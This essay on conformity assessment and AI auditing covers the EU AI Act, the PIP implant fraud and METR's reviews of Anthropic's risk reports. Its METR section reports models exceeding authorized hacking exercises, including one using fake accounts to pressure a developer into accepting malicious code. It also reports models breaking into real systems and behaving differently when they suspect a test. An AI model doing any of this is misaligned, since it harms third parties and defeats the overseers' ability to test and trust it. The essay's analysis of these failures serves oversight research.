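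## Conformity assessment: breast implants and the EU AI Act

Auditors under the Digital Services Act examine services that are already running. For products such as toys, lifts and pacemakers, the EU's main check is a conformity assessment, in which someone has to show that the product meets the legal requirements before it can be sold there. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies the same method to AI systems it classes as high-risk.

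No AI system has yet had to pass a conformity assessment under the AI Act, because the EU has postponed the rules to December 2027 and August 2028. However, the EU has long used conformity assessments for medical devices. Their best-known failure in that field involved breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP's certifier visited the factory for years without noticing that the implants contained unapproved silicone.

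### How a product gets its CE mark

EU product laws set general requirements and leave the details to technical standards. For example, the law requires that toys for small children not present a choking hazard. Under the European toy standard's test for this, a small part fails if it fits inside a cylinder roughly the size of a young child's throat.

Private organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, write these standards. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains for AI, the Commission reviews a finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then gives a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless somebody shows otherwise. Manufacturers may prove compliance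 in other ways, but this usually takes more work and leaves more room for dispute.

How dangerous a product is largely determines who assesses it. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes eight basic procedures, lettered A to H, from which EU legislators choose. Under procedure A, manufacturers assess their own products. Others require a notified body, which is a state-authorised certifier, usually private and paid by the manufacturer. The notified body may examine a specimen of the product or, under procedure H, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, which consists of written procedures, responsibilities and records for design and production.

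At the end of the assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the letters CE on the product. The CE mark has its own expectation gap, because for many products only the manufacturer has tested the product, but a shopper could easily take the mark to mean that an official has.

### The PIP breast implants

Breast implants needed assessment by a notified body, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to audit its quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. French health inspectors later went there after surgeons reported that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. In 2010, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) recounts, it emerged that PIP had been using low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told French police that staff had hidden the evidence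 before TÜV's auditors came.

TÜV's work was control of control, since it audited the system that was supposed to keep bad silicone out of the implants. PIP could keep that system in order for audits while filling the implants with bad silicone. The warning came from doctors who saw the harm in their patients.

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

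Her argument usefully corrects the idea that auditors fail because they read paperwork. Some of PIP's paperwork bore directly on the hazard, but TÜV did not look at it. A quality manual looks the same whatever goes into the implants, but a company's invoices will show whether it bought enough medical silicone to fill the implants it sold.

The lower German courts dismissed Schmitt's claim. According to the law firm CMS, Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what patients could expect from a notified body. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that, under the directive then in force, notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, the notified body had to take all the steps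 necessary to fulfil its obligations.

The court also held that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices, although under the judgment they did not have to examine a device until somebody else had found grounds for suspicion. The court left damages to national law, and Taylor Wessing (2017), another law firm, asked whether this had created more uncertainty, because each country's courts would apply different rules.

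The courts disagreed about TÜV's liability. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. The National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a commercial court in Toulon, France, had held TÜV liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

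The difference matters for what Power calls secondary risk. A certifier that can defeat a claim by proving it followed the procedure has little reason to do more. If a court can also ask whether a careful examiner would have found the fraud, the certifier has to do more of the work that protects patients in order to protect itself.

The EU replaced its medical-device rules in 2017. A notified body must now visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices or a sample from the production line. Power expects a scandal to produce more auditing, and the breast implant scandal did, but the new rules also require auditors to examine the product itself.

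Suppose, for illustration, that each unannounced visit has an independent one-in-three chance of exposing a fraud like PIP's. Eight visits would then have a 96% chance of exposing it at least once, while the legal minimum of two visits over ten years would have a 56% chance. If the company knows the dates in advance and can hide everything, each visit has almost no chance of exposing the fraud, and more visits hardly help.

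### What the maker of a hiring tool must do

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it has a listed sensitive use, such as in recruitment, education or law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or is such a product itself, and the product already requires an outside assessment. Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

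The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software for scoring job applicants, like the tools that New York's law covers. A company that sells a listed system can avoid the high-risk rules if it judges, and records in writing, that the system only does a narrow task or does not materially influence a decision. A tool that builds profiles of applicants does not qualify for this exemption.

The company needs a quality management system, which sets out how it designs and tests the tool, manages data, handles incidents and divides responsibility among staff. It must also write technical documentation that explains how the tool works, what data went into it, how accurate it is and what risks the company found. The tool must meet the act's requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and security. For instance, the company must examine its data for bias, which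 New York does not require.

Annex VI of the act, called "internal control", then lets the company assess itself, with no outside examination required before the sale. The company confirms that its quality management system meets the requirements, that the tool does too according to its documentation, and that the design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database.

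Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the company's quality management system and technical documentation. It can also test the AI system, and keeps the company under surveillance after approval. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI has no equivalent surveillance, so a company using Annex VI has to assess its quality system only once.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
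|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, law enforcement and most other listed uses | The provider, under Annex VI | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as remote identification or emotion recognition, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics without full use of such standards | A notified body, under Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
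| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

According to the act, the EU chose to limit the role of notified bodies outside regulated products, at least at first, because their experience is in product safety, while a hiring tool mainly threatens people's rights. This is a fair concern about their competence, but it does not make the company a better judge of its own product.

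New York requires a published outside audit of hiring tools but sets no pass mark. The EU AI Act sets requirements that a hiring tool can fail, but the vendor judges whether its own tool meets them, and applicants have no right to read the technical documentation.

After the sale, a substantial modification to the system requires a new conformity assessment. The provider must also collect information on how the system performs in use and report serious incidents. This monitoring is the part of the procedure most likely to show whether earlier findings match outcomes, but outcomes are hard to judge in hiring. Surgeons could see that PIP's implants had ruptured, whereas a rejected applicant seldom learns whether a better-designed tool would have chosen differently.

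### One standard, and a delay

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to the dates in the table because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard was available and the rest were still in development.

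That standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management system. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything" and describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle.

The first AI standard is about procedures, like British Standard 5750, which Power discusses. That it came first proves little, since a management standard may be easier to agree on. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are to follow. It matters more whether any of them will include a test of the product itself, like the toy tester's cylinder.

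A standard for hiring tools could specify which groups to compare, how many applicants the comparison needs and what difference counts as a failure. If it only required providers to choose suitable measures and record the results, a company could pass by choosing measures on which its tool does well. EN 18286 applies to every sector, so it can hardly set an error rate that makes sense for both screening job applicants and reading X-rays.

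Standards also determine whether anyone outside the company has to assess the system. A provider of biometric AI can assess its own system if it fully applies them. Makers of some other products, including certain toys and boats, can also avoid a notified body if they use harmonised standards or official substitutes that cover all the act's requirements for the AI system. A vague standard would therefore make the requirements easy to meet and remove the outside assessor who might have objected.

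It therefore matters who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that the process had no public minutes or list of participants and that participants were bound by confidentiality rules. The *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the process by citing a code of conduct that participants must follow and are told about at the start of each meeting.

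The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In a letter to the Commission, she called these issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights. The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). Anjinho still asked for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

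Bodies outside industry also have a role in the process. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it reviews each standard before giving it legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But the delay has put pressure on consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a draft with enough support in its main consultation could skip the final vote, with any comments addressed in the next version. It describes this measure as exceptional and temporary, but a company could still rely on the uncorrected version in the meantime.

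### Checking the company or checking the AI

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, which assesses the competence of certifiers, make the best case for examining a company's procedures as well as its product. Some AI systems keep learning after they are sold, and others behave in ways that tests cannot fully predict. A single inspection reveals little about how such a system will behave later, so an examiner also needs to know how the company will notice and handle changes. By contrast, a test at any time would have detected PIP's silicone.

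They found that the original AI Act did not always require this. Where AI formed part of a regulated product, a notified body could examine the AI without assessing the company's quality management system, if the law covering that product did not require it. The Commission's first draft of the Omnibus would have added an assessment of the quality system but deleted the provisions on examining the AI's technical documentation and testing. In some cases, a notified body could then have approved the company's procedures without assessing the AI.

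The final text closes both gaps. It requires an assessment of the quality management system, keeps the provisions on technical documentation and testing, and adds continuing surveillance. This is some evidence against a general drift towards paperwork, because lawmakers had a draft that allowed it and chose a stricter version.

Custom-made software that informs decisions about diagnosis can also fall outside the act's high-risk rules, even if an error could kill the patient. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires an outside assessment, and most custom-made medical devices are exempt from one. The Omnibus took machinery out of the act's main procedure, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

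The supply of notified bodies is uncertain too. Team-NB, an association of medical-device certifiers, expected authorities to begin approving notified bodies for AI in early 2027 at the earliest, leaving less than two years to approve them and assess the devices. Its members want a simpler route to approval, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. As a stopgap, existing notified bodies for regulated products may assess the AI in those products if an authority has already checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

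Experience with implants or lifts does not make a certifier competent to judge machine learning. The Omnibus therefore classifies approvals by technology as well as by product, with separate codes for systems that process images, text or sound, for generative AI, and for newer types such as AI agents. An authority can approve a certifier for image analysis and refuse it for agents. How well this works will depend on how strictly authorities test certifiers' competence in each technology.

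The Omnibus also changes who engages the notified body in a few cases. PIP chose and paid TÜV itself. If a company builds a high-risk biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission will be responsible for any compulsory outside assessment. The Commission will choose a notified body to act on its behalf and can withdraw the job if the work is poor, though the company will still pay the fee.

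### What stands behind self-assessment

In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) take up the argument that self-assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards provide too little oversight. They add that the AI Act gives independent researchers and civil society no right of access to a system's data, whereas the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers some access to platforms' data. Outsiders can still test what they can reach, as the researcher who checked X's advertisement archive did, but few can send thousands of test applications through an employer's hiring software.

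Defenders of the EU method would reply that self-assessment is only the first step. The declaration is a legal statement that the provider may later have to prove. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products on sale, can demand the documentation, test a system and order it off the market. Most breaches of the high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though for smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two.

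The Commission's AI Office will do this job for most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest platforms. The Omnibus lets it inspect premises, order companies to give access to their systems and appoint independent auditors. Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can also obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority. The paperwork is useful here because an investigator handling a complaint about a hiring tool can see whether the company tested for the problem.

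All this depends on somebody opening an investigation. New York's regulator had a law to enforce but hardly looked for breaches. The EU's authorities will have stronger powers, but they are being set up late, which the Omnibus gives as a reason for the delay. They have no track record, so nobody can say how often they will test a system that its maker has passed, or how often the result will match the maker's file.

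Jacobs and colleagues stress that a CE mark does not protect a company from product liability claims, so the maker of an AI medical device has a financial reason to look beyond the required checks. The maker of a hiring tool has less to fear. EU product liability law covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination by itself. A rejected applicant would have to use discrimination law and would first need some reason to suspect the software. Liability therefore offers the least protection against tools like these, which also need no outside examiner before sale.

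Many hiring tools may avoid the procedure for some time. A system lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027 does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly after that date, and the provider can keep selling new copies of it. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. A vendor therefore has a reason to release its tool by November 2027 and to describe later changes as minor. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for most tools, but the vendor will be the first to judge whether a change is significant.

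## Outside review of frontier models: METR and Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic, the American company that builds the Claude AI models, publishes much of its own risk assessment, whereas the maker of a hiring tool in the EU will keep its technical documentation for the authorities. Anthropic's risk reports set out how dangerous it thinks its models are and how well its safeguards work, and it lets outsiders criticise the reports in public. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the most capable AI models, has reviewed several of the reports. In October 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned models was low, but wrote that the evidence fell far short of ruling misalignment out.

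### Testing a model and reviewing a report about it

METR's staff sometimes test a model by giving it tasks. In a pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. At other times, METR's staff read a developer's argument about its models and judge whether the evidence supports it.

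Power distinguished engineering quality control from audit. An engineer who takes a light bulb off the production line and switches it on is doing quality control, while someone who checks that the factory has a procedure for testing bulbs is auditing. Running a model on tasks is like switching on the bulb. It differs from the British audits Power described because a model can fail the test even if its maker's paperwork is excellent.

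Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided an example in August 2026. In a hacking exercise, it had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched on internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Reading a policy document would not have revealed this behaviour. But the test itself caused some of the harm, and AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in such exercises.

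Tests of behaviour have other limits. METR chose its 38 tasks to put a quick upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do, but the model did too well for METR to set one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgement partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic.

A test of the model also cannot show whether anyone at the company would notice if an AI agent misbehaved there. Somebody has to read internal documents and question staff to find out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) combined both methods in a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

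### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low.

The argument has eight claims and is effectively a safety case, though Anthropic does not call it one. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. It then considers the misalignment it knows about, which it expects to do little harm, and two kinds it might have missed. It judges severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and argues that severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts has a low expected harm.

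Anthropic next argues that its safeguards, which include monitoring how staff and agents use models inside the company, would probably limit the damage in most of these cases. For pervasive misalignment, it calls this only "somewhat likely". Its remaining claims are that it has thought about the threats sufficiently and that there is little risk of anyone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

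Anthropic supports its claim about pervasive misalignment with its experience of earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour. It thinks each of these makes hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

This works only if the four kinds of evidence would mislead for different reasons. Suppose each would wrongly reassure Anthropic about a badly misaligned model 40% of the time. If they are independent, all four will do so only 2.6% of the time. But a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could make several of them misleading at once, which might bring the figure much closer to 40%. Critics of the audit-risk formula likewise objected to multiplying risks that rise together.

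Anthropic acknowledges as limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that their behaviour may change suddenly as they get larger, and that they may recognise tests more often than it thinks. It also had Claude review the assessment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude objected that Anthropic had removed one of the incidents most informative about alignment from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still published the report.

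A company's own product is hardly an independent reviewer, but readers still learned from the objection that something important was missing. The Next Web also reports that senior people at Anthropic disagreed over whether to raise the stated level of risk, and that the company raised it. Anthropic would have had little reason to do that if it wrote these reports only to reassure people.

### What METR saw and concluded

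On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material the public could not see. They called their review "relatively lightweight".

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so its agreement about the risk was not an endorsement of those measures.

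Limited capability is a good reason to think a model safe, but it can quickly stop applying. A separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR's review covered models as of mid-July and appeared 14 weeks later. At double speed, those 14 weeks would bring about six months of progress at the old rate.

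The limits were still uncertain in July. The report also covered an unreleased model, Model 2, which The Next Web describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had not yet run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In other words, a misaligned model could have produced much of the same evidence. They also doubted that their own methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed, which limits how much anyone can learn from their agreement.

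Suppose a reader thinks high and low risk are equally likely, and METR would answer "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If METR would also answer "low" 60% of the time when the risk is high, its agreement should raise the reader's confidence that the risk is low from 50% to 61%. If METR would make that mistake only 10% of the time, the reader's confidence should rise to about 90%. METR gave no such figures, but its stated doubts put it closer to the first case than a reader of the headline might assume.

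The examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who saw only Anthropic's version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, which is an expectation gap of the kind accountants worry about. METR could not show the public these examples, but it could say that they made the monitoring look weaker.

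### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR had reached a similar verdict before. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development (R&D). Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

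In November, METR reviewed the same topic in Anthropic's August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but adds that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

| METR's review | What METR could see | Level of risk | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on automated R&D | Anthropic's February report and other non-public material | Agreed that it was very low | The evidence did not establish the conclusion |
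| October 2026, on misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Agreed that it was low | The evidence was far from ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026, on automated R&D | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Agreed that it was low | The models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |

A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence is supposed to qualify the opinion or disclaim it, even if the accounts are probably right. METR instead gives its best guess and explains how little of that guess depends on the company's argument. This is more useful than the disclaimers in the Digital Services Act audits, which left readers with no estimate. But a busy reader or a company's press office can quote METR's agreement and leave out the explanation.

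Power's thesis fits these reviews poorly in one respect. He predicted defensive, standard wording, but METR's reviewers named a miscounted survey answer and said that their own methods might miss the danger.

However, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all three reviews. That could be because the risk really was low, or because a reviewer who wants to be invited back finds it easier to criticise an argument than to reject its conclusion. The reviews don't show which explanation is right. A later incident might, and so would a review in which METR told Anthropic that the risk was too high.

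### Who pays METR and controls what it publishes

METR does not accept money from AI companies for its evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic paid nothing for the November assessment but supplied free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell access to their models. METR mostly used them to analyse data.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers its title's question with "No". Gyges points out that tokens are worth money, and traces some of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, had paid for that programme, and Gyges says Coefficient Giving's main backers are investors in Anthropic.

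METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

The funding argument is the weakest of these. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always intended the RAND money for METR but admits there is no proof, and METR has no fee to lose by being strict. METR's dependence on Anthropic for access is a better objection. X could hire a different auditor after a critical audit, and Anthropic could similarly replace METR, without having to break a paid contract. So far Anthropic has kept working with METR despite the criticism.

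For the October review, Anthropic supplied the only document the reviewers used. It could have redacted their work or stopped its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes to wording and method after Anthropic commented on the draft, but kept all its conclusions.

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced better terms for future work in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

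Closer access could make it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Scientific American that placing evaluators among a company's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, has a similar worry about evaluators who go to Friday staff drinks. But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because he considers a million documents as useless as none. Evaluators who question staff every week would probably get to know them, which could weaken their independence.

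For METR's November assessment, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The team saw far more than the October reviewers, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", a plausible reason that outsiders cannot check.

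Even so, the evaluators revealed that Anthropic was less certain about how much AI was speeding up its research than its public report suggested. The report said that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That wording was defensible, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

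Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so investigators should produce new evidence instead of checking boxes in a safety case. Published evidence would also let other scientists judge the evaluators. That would partly solve Power's problem that every auditor seems to need another auditor, but not if redactions were as extensive as November's.

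### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Anthropic has changed its documents in response to METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts that Anthropic shared. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, because Anthropic had revised the report in between. After the May review, METR expected another revision. Better documents are useful, but an organisation can keep improving them without making its product safer.

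The best evidence on what companies do beyond this comes from the Harvard Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. It examines what happened after outside evaluations. The researchers extracted 1,120 separate findings from 449 reports on frontier AI that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

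Most of these did not call for action. The researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. They then looked for a public statement in which the company credited the finding with prompting a specific and proportionate remedy, such as a changed model, a new safeguard or restricted access.

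| | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant-risk findings | 179 | 100% |
| With a documented company response of this kind | 25 | 14% |
| Without one | 154 | 86% |

Governments were not much more responsive. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure is the share of findings without a visible response, and companies may have fixed some of the problems without saying so. A company might keep quiet because describing the fix would help attackers, or because its lawyers prefer not to admit a fault. If companhad privately fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. A company might also have found the same problem first and seen no reason to credit anyone else. Some findings were only a few months old when the study appeared.

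The study's definition is still a reasonable way to judge whether an audit works, because someone exposed to the risk can't rely on a repair that nobody will confirm. The problem resembles New York's null compliance, but here the researchers started from a known list of hazards, so silence is more informative.

Anthropic's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows that visible responses do happen. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and AISI reported its own incident five days later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes changes to the company's practices over the previous month. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to alignment problems, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

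METR's involvement also led Anthropic to discover a fourth incident. The company had found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a session. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that the company overlooked the set of transcripts containing the fourth, and noticed them only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

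Power worries that organisations produce records only to satisfy the auditor. In this case, Anthropic gathered records for an outside reviewer, METR, and found that they showed a real break-in. The prospect of a review led to this discovery before METR had examined anything. This is some of the better evidence that outside review can help a company control the hazard, although a single case is little evidence of how often it does.

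### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a light bulb, a model may detect signs that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it detects those signs, the test will make it look safer than it is.

PIP's staff hid evidence before the certifier's visits, which they could do only because they knew when the visits would happen. A model that detects a test can change its behaviour without advance notice or help from anyone at the company, so an honest developer can pass misleading results to an honest reviewer.

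In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model was in fact being evaluated, and an attentive person given the same strange scenarios might well have had the same thought. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested 96% of the time, that it behaved differently as a result, or that it was trying to deceive anyone.

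The result does mean that testers seldom see how this model behaves when it has not considered that it might be in a test. How far that distorts the test results depends on how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use and how much the thought changes its behavior, neither of which the 96% figure measures.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it does not, and that it suspects a test in 96% of evaluations but only 10% of real tasks. It would then misbehave in about 1.8% of evaluations and 18% of real tasks. If suspicion did not affect its behaviour, the evaluations would be accurate even if the model suspected a test in every one. They would also be accurate if it suspected a test just as often in real tasks, at least until it learned to tell the difference.

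Testers could look only at the cases in which the model shows no suspicion, but there may be too few of them. If these make up 4% of 500 test cases, there are only 20. A model that misbehaved in 14% of such cases would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of behaving well in all 20. The model might also be suspicious in some of those 20 without showing it, because a model need not reveal everything that affects its behaviour.

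There is some direct evidence that models adapt to their audience. According to Krywko, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, after longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models.

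Specialists also disagree about what causes an apparent improvement. XenoSpectrum reports that both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the hacking incident, and that newer models behaved better. The two organizations disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. Better training would make the newer models safer in use as well, but awareness might make them safer only during tests.

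Of the four supports for Anthropic's claim about pervasive misalignment, evaluation awareness most weakens the company's assessment of model behaviour. METR relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities instead, which was sensible in July, but more capable models may be both more dangerous and better at recognising a test. Both inherent risk and detection risk in the audit-risk formula would then rise.

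Chiodo's answer is to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that records of ordinary use do not let researchers anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, which suggests using both kinds of evidence. Tests can put a model in dangerous situations that have not yet come up in real use, and records of real use can show whether its good behaviour in tests carries over.

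## The White House accord and the state laws on AI auditors

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic allowed it to. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and in the same year Illinois, California and Virginia passed laws on AI auditors. No auditor has reported under any of these measures yet, so only their wording can be judged so far.

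### Four layers of control

President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, using the administration's new term for AI. So did the leaders of six companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. The other three companies were Google, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

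1. Internal controls that monitor what the models can do and how well aligned they are, "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". The controls must also keep models from hacking other systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
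4. An independent committee of the board that oversees this work, receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes what they identify.

Large companies already oversee their accounts in much the same way. Managers run the financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm gives an opinion, and a committee of the board receives the reports.

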